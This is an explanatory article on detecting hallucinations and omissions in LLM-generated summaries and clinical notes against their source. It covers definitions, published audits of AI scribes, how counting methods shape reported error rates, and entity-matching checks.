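# Detecting omissions and hallucinations in generated text against a source document

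## What are omissions and hallucinations relative to a source?

People use large language models (LLMs) to restate existing material in new texts, such as summaries of articles and meetings, translations, reports built from database records, and clinical notes drafted from recordings of doctor's visits. The original material is the source, and the generated text is the output. A hallucination is content in the output that the source does not support, even if it is true. An omission is source content that belongs in the output but is missing from it. Software can look for both kinds of error by comparing the output with the source. A check that needs only these two, without a human-written model answer, is called reference-free.

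In an invented example, the source for a clinic visit contains six facts. The patient takes 10 mg of lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug; is allergic to penicillin; has had a headache for three days; has no fever; needs an ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), which the clinic has not yet booked; and has a dog. An LLM turns this into a note with four statements: the patient takes 20 mg of lisinopril, has had a headache for three days, has nausea, and has had the ECG. Only the headache statement matches the source, but a reader who was not at the visit would see nothing odd about the note.

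### Looking things up in both directions

A checker can test support by taking each statement in the output and looking it up in the source. It can test coverage by taking each piece of content in the source and looking for it in the output, in any wording. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, studied systems that turn database facts into sentences. They call a text correct if it mentions "all and only" the input facts, which requires both coverage ("all") and support ("only").

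For a summary, "all" is too much to ask, so the definition of an omission needs one more ingredient. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a system that marks likely errors in medical summaries, and their definitions are the cleanest available. Each output sentence $v$ gets a support label of 1 or 0. Each source sentence $u$ gets two labels: importance, which is 1 if the sentence belongs in a good summary, and coverage, which is 1 if the summary represents it. Then:

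$$\text{hallucinations} = \{v : \text{support}(v) = 0\}$$

$$\text{omissions} = \{u : \text{importance}(u) = 1 \text{ and } \text{coverage}(u) = 0\}$$

Here is the clinic note, classified by hand. First the output, statement by statement:

| Output statement | Support | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Takes lisinopril 20 mg | 0 (source has 10 mg) | Hallucination: alteration |
| Headache for three days | 1 | Correct |
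| Nausea | 0 (nothing in source) | Hallucination: addition |
| ECG done | 0 (source has it still to be booked) | Hallucination: alteration |

Then the source:

| Source content | Importance | Coverage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes lisinopril 10 mg | 1 | 0 | Omission, paired with the altered dose |
| Allergic to penicillin | 1 | 0 | Omission |
| Headache for three days | 1 | 1 | Conveyed |
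| No fever | 1 | 0 | Omission |
| ECG to be booked | 1 | 0 | Omission, paired with the altered ECG |
| Has a dog | 0 | 0 | Rightly left out |

The fever row is debatable. A doctor reading about a headache usually wants to know about fever, because the two together can point to an infection, so it gets a 1 here. Another clinician might not give it a 1.

Eight lookups fail, three from the output side and five from the source side. One of these, the omitted dog, is not an error. The other seven come from only five mistakes, because the wrong dose and the wrong ECG status each cause a failed lookup from both sides. The remaining three mistakes are an invented symptom, an omitted allergy and an omitted "no fever".

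### Alterations fail twice

An addition is a hallucination with no counterpart in the source, like the nausea. An alteration changes something the source contains. When 20 mg replaces 10 mg, the new figure fails the support test and the old one fails the coverage test, so a tool that adds up its lists of hallucinations and omissions counts one mistake as two. An alteration can also hide a missing task, because anyone who reads "ECG done" has no reason to book the ECG.

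Researchers classify these cases differently, so a published hallucination rate may or may not include wrong doses. The annotators in *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation* (2023) separately counted critical omissions, hallucinations such as added names or treatments, and "incorrect facts" such as a miscopied dose or age. *Have Your Text and Use It Too!* (2020), on data-to-text generation, also separates "value errors" from omissions and hallucinations, and creates training examples of them by replacing one value in a correct text with another from the same data. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) classes both wrong values and added material as hallucinations, and divides them by origin. Intrinsic hallucinations misrepresent material from the document and so are close to alterations,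 while extrinsic ones add material from outside it.

The count also depends on how finely a checker divides the text. Many methods first break it into atomic facts, short statements that each make one claim and can be checked alone. "Takes lisinopril 20 mg" contains two: the patient takes lisinopril, and the dose is 20 mg. The source supports the first, so only the dose is wrong. With coarser units, a summary may include only part of a unit. *Towards Understanding Omission in Dialogue Summarization* (Zou, Song and colleagues, 2022) describes a speaker who mentions "a friend who's a psychologist". The summary mentions the friend but leaves out the profession, and the paper counts the whole utterance as omitted.

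### Faithful to the source, or true in the world

A factual hallucination is a true statement that the source doesn't support. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) gives the example of a BBC article about asylum seekers that mentions "Mr Juncker". A model's one-sentence summary of the article begins with "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The title and first name are correct, but neither appears in the article.

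Such cases were common in the model they studied. Among 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 news summaries, they found 441 that were unsupported but true and 421 that were unsupported and either false or impossible to confirm. A year earlier, Maynez and colleagues had reported that a much larger share of extrinsic hallucinations, over 90%, were erroneous. The two studies looked at different models and counted different units (marked stretches of text in the earlier study, single items in the later one), and both predate current LLMs by years. The distinction between unsupported and false content is therefore more useful today than the rates.

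An output can also be true and still be a hallucination. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a passage states that water has a smell and the output states that water is odorless. Conversely, if the patient misremembered the dose and really takes 20 mg, a note with 10 mg would be faithful to the source but wrong.

Maynez and colleagues argue that adding true background knowledge that is not in the source can make a summary better, and Cao and colleagues agree. Bao and colleagues label clear hallucinations "benign" if a reader would accept or even welcome them. Accepting true additions seems reasonable for news, but it is harder to defend for a clinical note, which people later read as a record of what happened at the visit. Suppose a model writes that the patient had nausea, and the patient did mention nausea to a nurse in the corridor. Nothing in the source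 supports this, so the model was guessing, and a checker that has only the source cannot tell this correct guess from a wrong one.

A claim that the source doesn't support can still be true. Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, took 862 claims from notes that therapists had written themselves after rehabilitation sessions, and had five LLMs vote on whether the session transcript supported each one. The majority vote found support for 387, so more than half of the claims would count as hallucinations if the transcript were the only source. Many of these were things a therapist sees or measures but doesn't say aloud, such as how the patient walks.

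The word "hallucination" is also used in two senses. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how it widened from content not grounded in the input to include fluent content that is false. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured the effect of mixing the two senses. Under their faithfulness criterion, an answer is hallucinated if it contains any claim that the reference text does not support. Under their factual-correctness criterion, it is hallucinated only if it contains a claim that contradicts the reference or a specific detail that is false. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference is therefore hallucinated under the first criterion but not the second.

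In a study by Valjakka and colleagues, the wording of the instructions determined whether LLM judges measured faithfulness or factual correctness. Human annotators labelled 900 answers for factual correctness, and seven LLMs then judged the same answers under different instructions. When told to judge faithfulness, GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected 144 of the 300 answers from one model and missed no errors. When told to judge factual correctness, it wrongly rejected 40 and missed 17 errors. The task was question answering with very short reference answers, which leave nearly any elaboration unsupported, so the gap is probably smaller when the source is a full transcript.

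### Why the two directions are not mirror images

A claim in a summary that the source doesn't support is an error, because a summary isn't meant to add content. Source content missing from the summary is only a possible error, because a summary is meant to leave some things out and someone still has to judge whether that content belonged there.

Most source content missing from a summary is not an omission error, because summaries are meant to compress. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) took 2.9 million sentences from the notes of 5,000 hospital admissions and had an LLM label whether the clinician's own summary of the stay reflected each one. The LLM labeled 63.5% of the sentences as not reflected at all.

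Bedi and colleagues studied LLM-written summaries of 16 hospital-stay documents, which contained 1,808 sentences. Their labelling model judged 1,344 of these sentences uncovered by the summaries, but only 279 of those were also important, and therefore omissions. Two clinicians who independently labelled the same documents found similar numbers of omissions, 264 and 259. A tool that flagged every uncovered sentence as an omission would be wrong about four times in five. It would be wrong more often on 15 doctor–patient conversations, where only 27 of the 452 uncovered sentences were omissions.

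Omissions and hallucinations are symmetric in tasks where the system must express every fact it receives, because every fact then has an importance of 1 and importance drops out of the definition. Dušek and Kasner limit their two-way test to such tasks. When the generator is supposed to choose among the facts, they advise either checking only for hallucinations or running the two-way test against an explicit list of the chosen facts.

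Detecting omissions also differs from detecting hallucinations in what has to be checked. A checker looking for hallucinations can test each statement in the output. For omissions, as Lin and colleagues point out, there is no fixed set of claims to verify, so a detector has to go through the entire record and decide what mattered. The record can be far longer than the note. In the therapy sessions that Hossain and colleagues studied, a note had about one word for every thirteen in the record. Human reviewers face the same imbalance, because they can see a wrong statement on the page but have to remember the visit well enough to notice a missing one.

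An older approach uses a human-written reference summary to decide which content is important. Zou and colleagues define an omission as content that the reference includes and the output lacks. This works for building a test set, but in a working hospital the reference doesn't exist, because it is the document the LLM was asked to write. Deciding what is important without a reference is itself a hard problem.

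### Entailment, judges and scores

Two kinds of model do most of this checking. An entailment model performs natural language inference (NLI), which means deciding whether one text, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. To test support, the source is the premise and a statement from the output is the hypothesis. The source contradicts "takes lisinopril 20 mg" and leaves "nausea" open, and both statements fail because support requires implication. To test coverage, the output is the premise and a statement from the source is the hypothesis. An LLM judge is a general-purpose model with written instructions to make the same decisions. It can also give an opinion on how important an omission is, which an entailment model can't do. The note implies neither the penicillin allergy nor the dog, and an entailment model doesn't distinguish between the two omissions.

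Counting the results gives precision and recall. Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, define them over atomic facts:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{output facts that the source entails}}{\text{all output facts}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{source facts that the output entails}}{\text{all source facts}}$$

The clinic note has a precision of 1/4 and a recall of 1/6, or 1/5 if the detail about the dog is excluded. Comparing only the names of drugs, symptoms and tests would give it higher scores. Exact definitions vary. *FactEHR* (2024), which uses the same two ratios to test how well a model splits a clinical note into facts, computes recall over the note's sentences, weighting each by how many facts it seems to contain.

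Liu and colleagues had small open models rephrase hospital notes. Two of them, Llama and Mistral, reached precisions of 0.90 and 0.97 but recalls of only 0.59 and 0.81. On notes of more than 2,000 words, Llama's precision stayed at 0.90 while its recall fell to 0.31. That is a serious loss, because a rephrased note should keep the content of the original. A recall of 0.31 would be unremarkable for a one-paragraph summary, so recall over all source facts is hard to interpret without knowing how much the output was supposed to keep.

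Precision and recall describe a text, and judging a detector takes other measures. A detector flags passages for a person to check, and a flag where there is no error is a false alarm. False alarms can be reported as a share of all flags or as a share of all passages without errors, which is called the false-positive rate. The two are easy to confuse. For example, the tool that flags every uncovered sentence in the 16 hospital documents raises 1,065 false alarms, which are 79% of its flags and 70% of the 1,529 sentences that were not omissions.

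Many detectors give each passage a score and let the user choose the cut-off. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank errors above non-errors, without fixing a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen non-error. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a detector scores the clinic note's statements at 0.9 for the dose, 0.7 for the nausea, 0.4 for the headache and 0.3 for the ECG. Two of the three errors score higher than the one correct statement, the headache, so the AUROC is 2/3. A cut-off of 0.5 flags the dose and the nausea but misses the ECG. Lowering it to 0.25 catches the ECG but also wrongly flags the headache.

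## How often do they occur, and why do counts differ?

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of this kind. Some models hallucinate less than others, but much of that range comes from how researchers count. For example, four early audits all tested versions of GPT-4 and still reported very different figures. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its error rates are out of date, but researchers still use the same ways of counting.

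### A percentage of what?

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write 450 notes from 25 primary care consultations, using 18 set-ups for each consultation. Fifty doctors checked the notes, two per note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The reviewers found 191 hallucinated sentences among 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and 1,712 omitted sentences among 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%).

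Omissions were nine times as common as hallucinations, with about 3.8 omitted sentences per note and 0.4 hallucinated ones, by the doctors' count. The omission percentage is only a little over twice the hallucination percentage because it is calculated over the transcripts, which had nearly four times as many sentences as the notes.

A per-sentence rate also understates how often someone reading whole notes will encounter an error. Those 191 hallucinated sentences were 1.47% of all sentences, but they would affect 42% of the notes if no note had more than one. The true share of notes is probably lower, because some notes will have had several.

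*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) reports the share of summaries with errors. GPT-4 condensed 100 emergency department notes of about 800 words each into summaries of about 235 words, and two emergency-medicine residents reviewed each summary. They found at least one hallucination in 42% of the summaries, at least one relevant omission in 47%, and no errors in 33%.

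The residents counted contradictions of the note, such as a negative test reported as positive, separately as "inaccuracies" (10% of summaries), so the hallucinations behind the 42% figure are roughly what the previous section called additions. In 15 of the 48 hallucinations in their breakdown, the model had filled in text that someone had blacked out to protect the patient's privacy. A hospital that summarizes its own unredacted records wouldn't have that problem.

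In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians tried a GPT-4 summarizer built into their hospital's record system and wrote free-text feedback on 147 summaries. Two reviewers sorted the feedback and found 46 remarks about missing information and 5 about hallucinated or wrong information. Nobody compared the summaries with the charts line by line, so these counts leave out errors the physicians didn't notice. The tool could process only 8,192 tokens (a few thousand words) at a time, so it sometimes didn't receive the notes containing the missing facts.

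A newer pilot at Stanford also used feedback from physicians, this time on a tool that drafts summaries of hospital stays (Stanford University, 2026). Physicians reported omissions in 25% of 100 summaries, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%, according to TechTarget.

The Ontario figures count the products that had problems. The province had approved 20 vendors of AI scribes, which listen to a medical visit and draft the note. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed tests of these products on two simulated conversations, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). All 20 had some problem. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) reports that more than half gave incorrect medical information, 45% hallucinated and 30% left things out.

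The 45% figure means that nine of the 20 products hallucinated at least once. It doesn't measure how often each one did, because a product that invented something once counts the same as one that invents something in every note. The institute dates the tools to the period up to summer 2025, and Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) reports the consultant Will Falk's objection that better generations have appeared since the tests.

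| Audit | Unit | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentences (of the note; of the transcript) | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Williams and colleagues | Summaries with at least one | 42% | 47% |
| Kahl and colleagues | Comments on 147 summaries | 5 | 46 |
| Stanford pilot, in TechTarget | Summaries where a physician reported one | 2% | 25% |
| Office of the Auditor General of Ontario | Products with at least one in the test | 45% | 30% |

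No two rows share both a unit and a method, so the table can't be used to rank the tools. It does show more omissions than hallucinations everywhere except Ontario.

### Fewer hallucinations, but worse ones

Error counts alone don't show severity, and in two studies hallucinations were more often serious than omissions. Asgari and colleagues classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, which was true of 44% of the hallucinations and 16.7% of the omissions. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) tested seven commercial scribes on eight acted consultations and had four doctors rate every error for severity from 1 to 5. The ratings averaged 4 or more for 18.8% of the hallucinations and 5.3% of the omissions. But omissions made up 83.8% of all the errors, so they still accounted for 60% of the severe ones.

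The emergency summaries are an exception. An attending physician scored their omissions as slightly more harmful on average than their hallucinations (0.67 against 0.42, on a scale up to 7), possibly because many of the hallucinations were routine advice about when to come back. The most harmful error was still a hallucination, in which the model filled a redacted gap with vertigo "likely due to a stroke" for a patient who had a migraine.

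Error counts also depend heavily on the instructions given to the model. In one of the 18 set-ups that Asgari and colleagues tried, GPT-4 extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from that list, and the doctors found 54 hallucinations and 235 omissions across 25 notes. In another, with a fixed structure and detailed style rules, they found 3 hallucinations (two major) and 54 omissions (all minor). The headline rates are averages over set-ups like these, a mixture that no clinic would use.

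The paper compares its best set-ups favourably with human-written notes, which an earlier study had found to contain one error and four omissions on average. The comparison is weak because different people did the counting in each study. All the authors list an affiliation with Tortus AI, and some of the prompts they tested came from the company's product.

### A census of three commercial scribes

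*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent audit and the one that also examined its own counting. It put the same 142 consultations through three unnamed commercial scribes. The researchers took 102 of the consultations from public collections of acted or simulated visits and wrote the other 40 themselves. One scribe wrote each note in two formats, bringing the total to 565 notes, most of them from August 2026. The researchers then used language models to check the notes for errors in three steps.

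1. Claude Opus 5 went through every note 12 times. Eleven of the passes each looked for one known type of error, such as a wrong dose, and the last looked for anything else. This produced 13,678 candidate errors.
2. The same model rated how important each candidate was. The researchers dropped the ones it rated low, which left 5,898.
3. Two models, Claude Opus 5 again and GPT-5.5, each read the full note and transcript and tried to refute each candidate. Both kept 423 and both refuted 4,663. They split on 812, and a third model, GPT-5.4, upheld 195 of those.

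That left 618 verified findings in 177 notes. The main result is that 31.3% of notes had at least one verified error (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The 618 findings include duplicates, because two passes could catch the same error. Fox and colleagues estimate about 265 distinct errors, which is a good reason to count notes rather than findings.

Just over a third of the findings (207) were wrong versions of something in the consultation, which this report calls alterations. There were also 181 additions and 143 omissions, and most of the rest were text in the wrong part of the note. By subject, the largest group concerned allergies and medicines. In one case, a doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note listed half that dose. In another, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the note listed an aspirin allergy. The patient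 had chest pain, so the false allergy could have kept them from getting a drug they needed.

The scribes also filled gaps with invented details. One called a patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug, when the name was inaudible in the recording. Two of the three products reported physical examinations for consultations held by telephone. All three recorded planned tests as done, including an ECG that the clinic still had to arrange. The fictional clinic note in the previous section contains the same mistake.

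The 31.3% figure depends on the mix of consultations. It was 43.4% for the acted UK primary care visits and 13.5% for a small set that one of the researchers wrote. It also depends on the information the scribes had. None had the patient's record, which in a real clinic would often supply the name and sex. Excluding invented identities and dates, the figure falls to 24.8%.

### The same candidates under a lenient instruction

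In the third step, the models were instructed to refute a candidate "if at all defensible" or if they were uncertain. Paraphrase, normal documentation habits, reasonable inference and clinically unimportant differences were grounds for refuting it. To find out how much this strictness mattered, the researchers drew 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidates, and had Claude Opus 5 review them again under a lenient instruction. It now had to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note went into the record, even if the point was minor or arguable. The model, evidence and settings stayed the same.

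In the invented clinic note, the wrong lisinopril dose would count as an error under either instruction. The missing "no fever" probably wouldn't count under the strict one, since a reviewer could defend the omission.

| Review | Candidates verified | Notes with a verified error | Omissions, as a share of verified findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 alone, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
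| GPT-5.5 alone, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| Both, with the tiebreak, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 alone, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% | 28.2% |

Changing only the instruction, from strict to lenient, raised the share of candidate findings that the same model verified from 9.3% to 79.0%. The lenient review kept every finding that the strict panel had kept and added 889 more. The same notes therefore have an error rate of 28% or 97%, depending on what the reviewer counts as worth reporting. The choice of reviewing model also matters, since GPT-5.5 found errors in about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 did under the strict instruction. Adding a second model and a tiebreak barely changed the totals.

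The strict panel verified 4.3% of the candidate errors involving text under the wrong heading, while the lenient reviewer verified 88.5%. The gap reflects a difference in standards, because a reviewer is more likely to count a misplaced sentence as an error when judging whether the note needs tidying than when judging whether it is wrong.

Fox and colleagues say that neither figure is the true rate, which seems right. The strict figure is closer to measuring how many notes contain something hard to excuse, and the lenient one to measuring how many a careful colleague would send back. Both are useful to know. Neither figure includes errors that no search pass proposed, and nobody checked the 7,780 candidates that the importance rating removed.

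Fox and colleagues describe two studies from companies that sell scribes in which the rate also depended on how the notes were judged, so a company could truthfully advertise either the higher or the lower figure. Vachhani and colleagues (2026) cut the share of flagged content in one set of notes from 35.2% to 9.1% by accepting clinically reasonable inferences as supported. Bergman and colleagues (2026) report that an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of their product's notes, while clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2%.

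### Why omissions are 23% of errors here and 54% to 86% elsewhere

Omissions were 23.1% of the verified findings in the census. The percentages were far higher in other audits of clinical notes. Fox and colleagues cite Biro and colleagues (2025), who reported 83% for one product and 54% for another, and Anderson and colleagues (2025), who reported 76.3%. Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024) report the highest figure, 86.3%, in *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*.

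The census attributes the gap to its method rather than to scribes rarely omitting things. Its strict panel verified 24.6% of the candidates from the search for fabricated content but only 6.1% of those from the search for omissions. Confirming an omission, unlike confirming a fabrication, requires judging what belonged in the note, and a reviewer told to refute each candidate can nearly always argue that the missing content didn't belong.

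The panel also counted a fact as present if it appeared anywhere in the note. When another model pass re-examined 40 omissions the panel had rejected, 10 turned out to have been rejected for this reason. A clinician might still call a fact missing if it wasn't in the section where a colleague would look for it.

The strict review can't fully explain the gap. If the panel had verified the 1,284 candidates from the omission search at the same rate as fabrications, it would have kept about 316 of them instead of 78. Omissions would then make up roughly 45% of all findings, which is still below the lowest figure elsewhere. The lenient review kept most of the candidates, but omissions were still only 28.2% of its findings, and they were just 31.1% of the candidates in that sample. Much of the gap must therefore come from the search for candidates, or from the products and consultations themselves.

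Only one of the 11 targeted passes in the census looked for omissions. Kernberg and colleagues, by contrast, had clinical experts list the elements that a good note for each of 14 simulated visits should contain. Raters then looked for each element in notes that ChatGPT-4 had written from a one-line prompt, and counted every missing element as an omission. They found an average of 23.6 errors per case, about 20 of which were omissions. A longer checklist would have raised the omission count for the same notes without changing the number of additions.

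Products also differ. The same reviewers read both products in the Biro study, so a change of reviewer doesn't explain the gap between 83% and 54%. The share of errors that are omissions can also mislead, because it rises if a vendor halves its hallucinations and changes nothing else.

Counting affected notes avoids that last problem and gives closer results. The census found a verified omission in 15.4% of notes. In a pilot by Taylor and colleagues (2026), which Fox and colleagues use for comparison, physicians judged 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and reported accidental omissions in 18%. The agreement is encouraging, but with such different methods it could also be chance.

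### What the clinicians confirmed

Language models did the counting, so people had to check the census. A physician reviewed 21 of the verified findings without knowing which candidates the panel had kept, and agreed with 20. This physician was an author of the study and had designed the method. An independent clinician then reviewed 12 other findings and agreed with all of them. Both reviewers had the full note and transcript.

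The clinicians also saw, mixed in among these, 13 candidates that the panel had rated important but rejected, and they judged all 13 to be genuine errors. That fits the lenient result and suggests that practising doctors apply a standard some way below the panel's. But the clinicians rejected only one item in 46 across both sessions, and none of the items was a deliberate fake. We therefore can't tell from this check whether the list of errors is nearly all correct or the clinicians tend to agree when shown an alleged error.

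More reviewers wouldn't necessarily settle the count. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were real. Their agreement score was 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The authors work at Composo, which builds commercial tools for evaluating AI output. Composo doesn't sell a scribe, so it has no product in the comparison, but it has an interest in buyers caring about how error rates are measured, which is the paper's main message. The authors released their prompts, the models' verdicts and the transcript evidence for every finding, so other people can check much of the work. They withheld the notes because the scribes' terms of service restrict republication.

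### Beyond medicine

All of these audits are medical, and there is little comparable evidence from other fields. In *Dont ignore omissions!*, Ehud Reiter, a researcher in language generation, reports a search of the papers from two large 2025 conferences on language technology. At one, 96 papers mentioned hallucination and none mentioned omission. At the other, 64 mentioned hallucination and one mentioned omission. Reiter lists law, translation, risk reporting, weather forecasts and general summarization as fields where people have reported omissions as a serious problem, but gives no rates. Reiter knows of no study outside medicine that claims omissions are a bigger problem than hallucinations.

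In the news study described in the previous section, Cao and colleagues looked only for unsupported details, so their results don't show how much the summaries left out. There is also no good reason to assume that a rate measured on a ten-minute doctor's visit holds for a two-hour board meeting, which has more content to omit and usually no template that lists what the minutes must contain.

### What a published rate has to state

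The unit of a reported rate matters most. The rate may be a share of sentences, notes, errors or products, and an omission rate may be a share of the source or of the output. The definition matters nearly as much, including whether reasonable inferences count as hallucinations. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, for instance, raters marked conclusions as hallucinations only because nobody on the call had said them. For omissions, readers also need to know who decided what belonged in the text and whether a fact in the wrong section counts as present.

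Counts also depend on the severity cut-off, which is easy to leave out and can't be inferred from the figure alone. For example, Fox and colleagues point to a vendor's published figure of 90.2% for captured information, which treats missing information as a defect only if it is major or critical.

The report should also describe how the reviewers searched and give their instructions, the model or product version, the date, the prompt and the kind of source. The census gives only dates for its notes because version numbers weren't available for any of the three scribes.

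Hallucination rates in AI notes are also easier to interpret alongside rates in human-written notes, provided the same reviewers apply the same rules to both. In one vendor's study, which the census paper cites, reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' own notes for the same visits. The 20% might mean that doctors invent things surprisingly often, or that reviewers counted things the doctor saw but never said, as with the therapists' notes in the previous section. The census has no human-written notes, so it can't show whether scribes make records better or worse.

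Finally, a rate needs a confidence interval, especially if a buyer is using it to choose between products. The 115-note sample gave 27.8% under the strict panel, with an interval from 20.5% to 36.6%. A hospital that audits that many notes can roughly estimate a product's rate, but it can't reliably distinguish two products whose true rates differ by ten points.

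## What does comparing entities in both directions catch?

The simplest automatic check compares only entities, the specific things a text mentions, such as people, drugs, symptoms, tests, dates and amounts. Entities that appear only in the output may be additions, and those that appear only in the source may be omissions. *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (2022) gives an example in which a model's summary of a news article left out "Royal Marine" and added "Hampshire", which the article doesn't mention.

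The method is fast, and a reader can follow every step. It is good at finding wrong names and numbers, but it misses wrong claims that use the right names.

### The comparison, step by step

1. Extract the entities from both texts and give each one a type, such as drug, dose or symptom. The usual tool is a named-entity recognition (NER) model.
2. Normalise them, so that "3 days" and "three days", or 0.01 g and 10 mg, become the same item.
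3. Match each entity in one text with its counterpart in the other.
4. List the entities left over on each side.
5. Pair leftovers that have the same type and context, and report each pair as a possible alteration. The remaining leftovers are possible additions and omissions.

The source in the clinic example has eight entities and the note has six:

| Where the entity appears | Entities |
|---|---|
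| In both texts | lisinopril, headache, three days, ECG |
| Only in the output | 20 mg, nausea |
| Only in the source | 10 mg, penicillin, fever, dog |

Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, score the first direction as precision against the source. If $N(h)$ is the number of entities in the generated text and $N(h \cap s)$ the number of those with a match in the source, then:

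$$\text{entity precision} = \frac{N(h \cap s)}{N(h)} = \frac{4}{6}$$

They define recall only against a human-written reference summary. Dividing by the number of entities in the source, $N(s)$, gives a version that needs no reference:

$$\text{entity recall} = \frac{N(h \cap s)}{N(s)} = \frac{4}{8}$$

*Entity-driven Fact-aware Abstractive Summarization of Biomedical Literature* (2022) reports both scores against the source article.

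The pairing step then joins 10 mg and 20 mg because both are doses of lisinopril. A checker that ignored context and matched by type alone would also pair fever with nausea, since both are symptoms, and wrongly report that the note had changed one into the other.

With correct pairing, the checker flags a changed dose, the addition of nausea, and the omission of penicillin, fever and the dog. Four of these five flags are correct, and the one for the dog is a false alarm. The checker misses the fifth mistake, "ECG done", because "ECG" appears in both texts.

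### Deciding that two names mean the same thing

Steps 1 to 3 take most of the work. Choosing which entity types to extract crudely filters for importance. An extractor limited to medical terms would never flag the dog, but such a choice can also exclude things that matter. Hossain and colleagues point out that MEDCON, a score that compares two clinical notes by their shared medical concepts, excludes procedures and activities. Those make up most of a therapist's note.

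Simple rules can handle differences in capital letters, number words and units, but not synonyms. One way to match synonyms is to use an ontology, which gives each concept a single identifier and lists its names. For example, the tool MedCat links phrases in clinical text to an ontology, so that "hypertension" and "high blood pressure" count as the same concept.

Another solution is to use a model such as SapBERT, which turns medical terms into lists of numbers so that synonyms end up close together. The checker counts two terms as a match if their similarity is above a threshold. In *SPEER*, Adams, Zucker and Elhadad (2024) labelled 1,000 pairs of terms by hand and found that a threshold of 0.75 agreed best with their labels. Hossain and colleagues use 0.80 and also accept a concept whose name appears word for word in the note.

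Matching terms too loosely hides errors, while matching them too strictly raises false alarms. Adams and colleagues join every pair of terms that scores above the threshold and treat each connected group as one concept. In their example, this puts "leukocytosis", an abnormally high white blood cell count, in the same group as "WBC count", the test that measures it. A summary that mentions only the test would therefore get credit for the diagnosis too.

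For news, Nan and colleagues count a name of several words as a match if any part of it, other than a word like "the", appears in the source. This correctly accepts "Barack Obama" when the article says only "Obama", but it would also accept "Michelle Obama". They checked the extraction and matching by hand on ten human-written summaries and found no mistakes, but ten summaries are too few to show how often such false matches occur. When they used the method to clean training data, they ignored dates, times and numbers because these take too many forms to match reliably, but doing the same in a clinic would leave the lisinopril dose unchecked.

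### Errors that pass and flags that shouldn't be there

These invented examples show how the comparison goes wrong:

| Problem | Source | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | No fever | Fever | Match, so the error passes |
| Planned versus done | ECG to be booked | ECG done | Match, so the error passes |
| Wrong person | Mother has diabetes | Patient has diabetes | Match, so the error passes |
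| Coreference | Amlodipine is fine; lisinopril gave me a cough, so I stopped it | Takes lisinopril; stopped amlodipine because of a cough | All match, so the error passes |
| Paraphrase | Gets winded on the stairs | Breathless on exertion | Two false alarms |
| Extraction error | "left knee pain" extracted | "knee pain" extracted from the same phrase | Two false alarms |

Coreference means that different words refer to the same thing, as "it" and "lisinopril" do here. The extractor skips "it", so the checker has no record of which drug the patient stopped.

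The first four problems all come from comparing names without comparing what the text says about them. Comparing numbers has the same weakness. If a patient takes lisinopril 10 mg and amlodipine 5 mg and the note swaps the doses, both texts still contain the same drugs and doses. Precision and recall are therefore both 1, even though the note gives the wrong dose for each drug.

Paraphrases and extraction errors cause false alarms, often in pairs. If the comparison fails to match a paraphrase to the original phrase, it flags the paraphrase as an addition and the original as an omission. The pairing step may then combine these into one reported alteration, which is still wrong. If the extractor misses a drug only in the source, a correct statement in the note looks invented. If it misses the drug only in the note, the drug looks omitted. If it misses the drug in both texts, the comparison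 flags nothing, even if the dose is wrong.

### Adding attributes and relations

A checker can catch more of these errors if it stores attributes and relations as well as entity names. An attribute describes one entity, for example whether a symptom is present, whether a test is planned or done, or which person the entity concerns. A relation links two entities, such as a drug and its dose.

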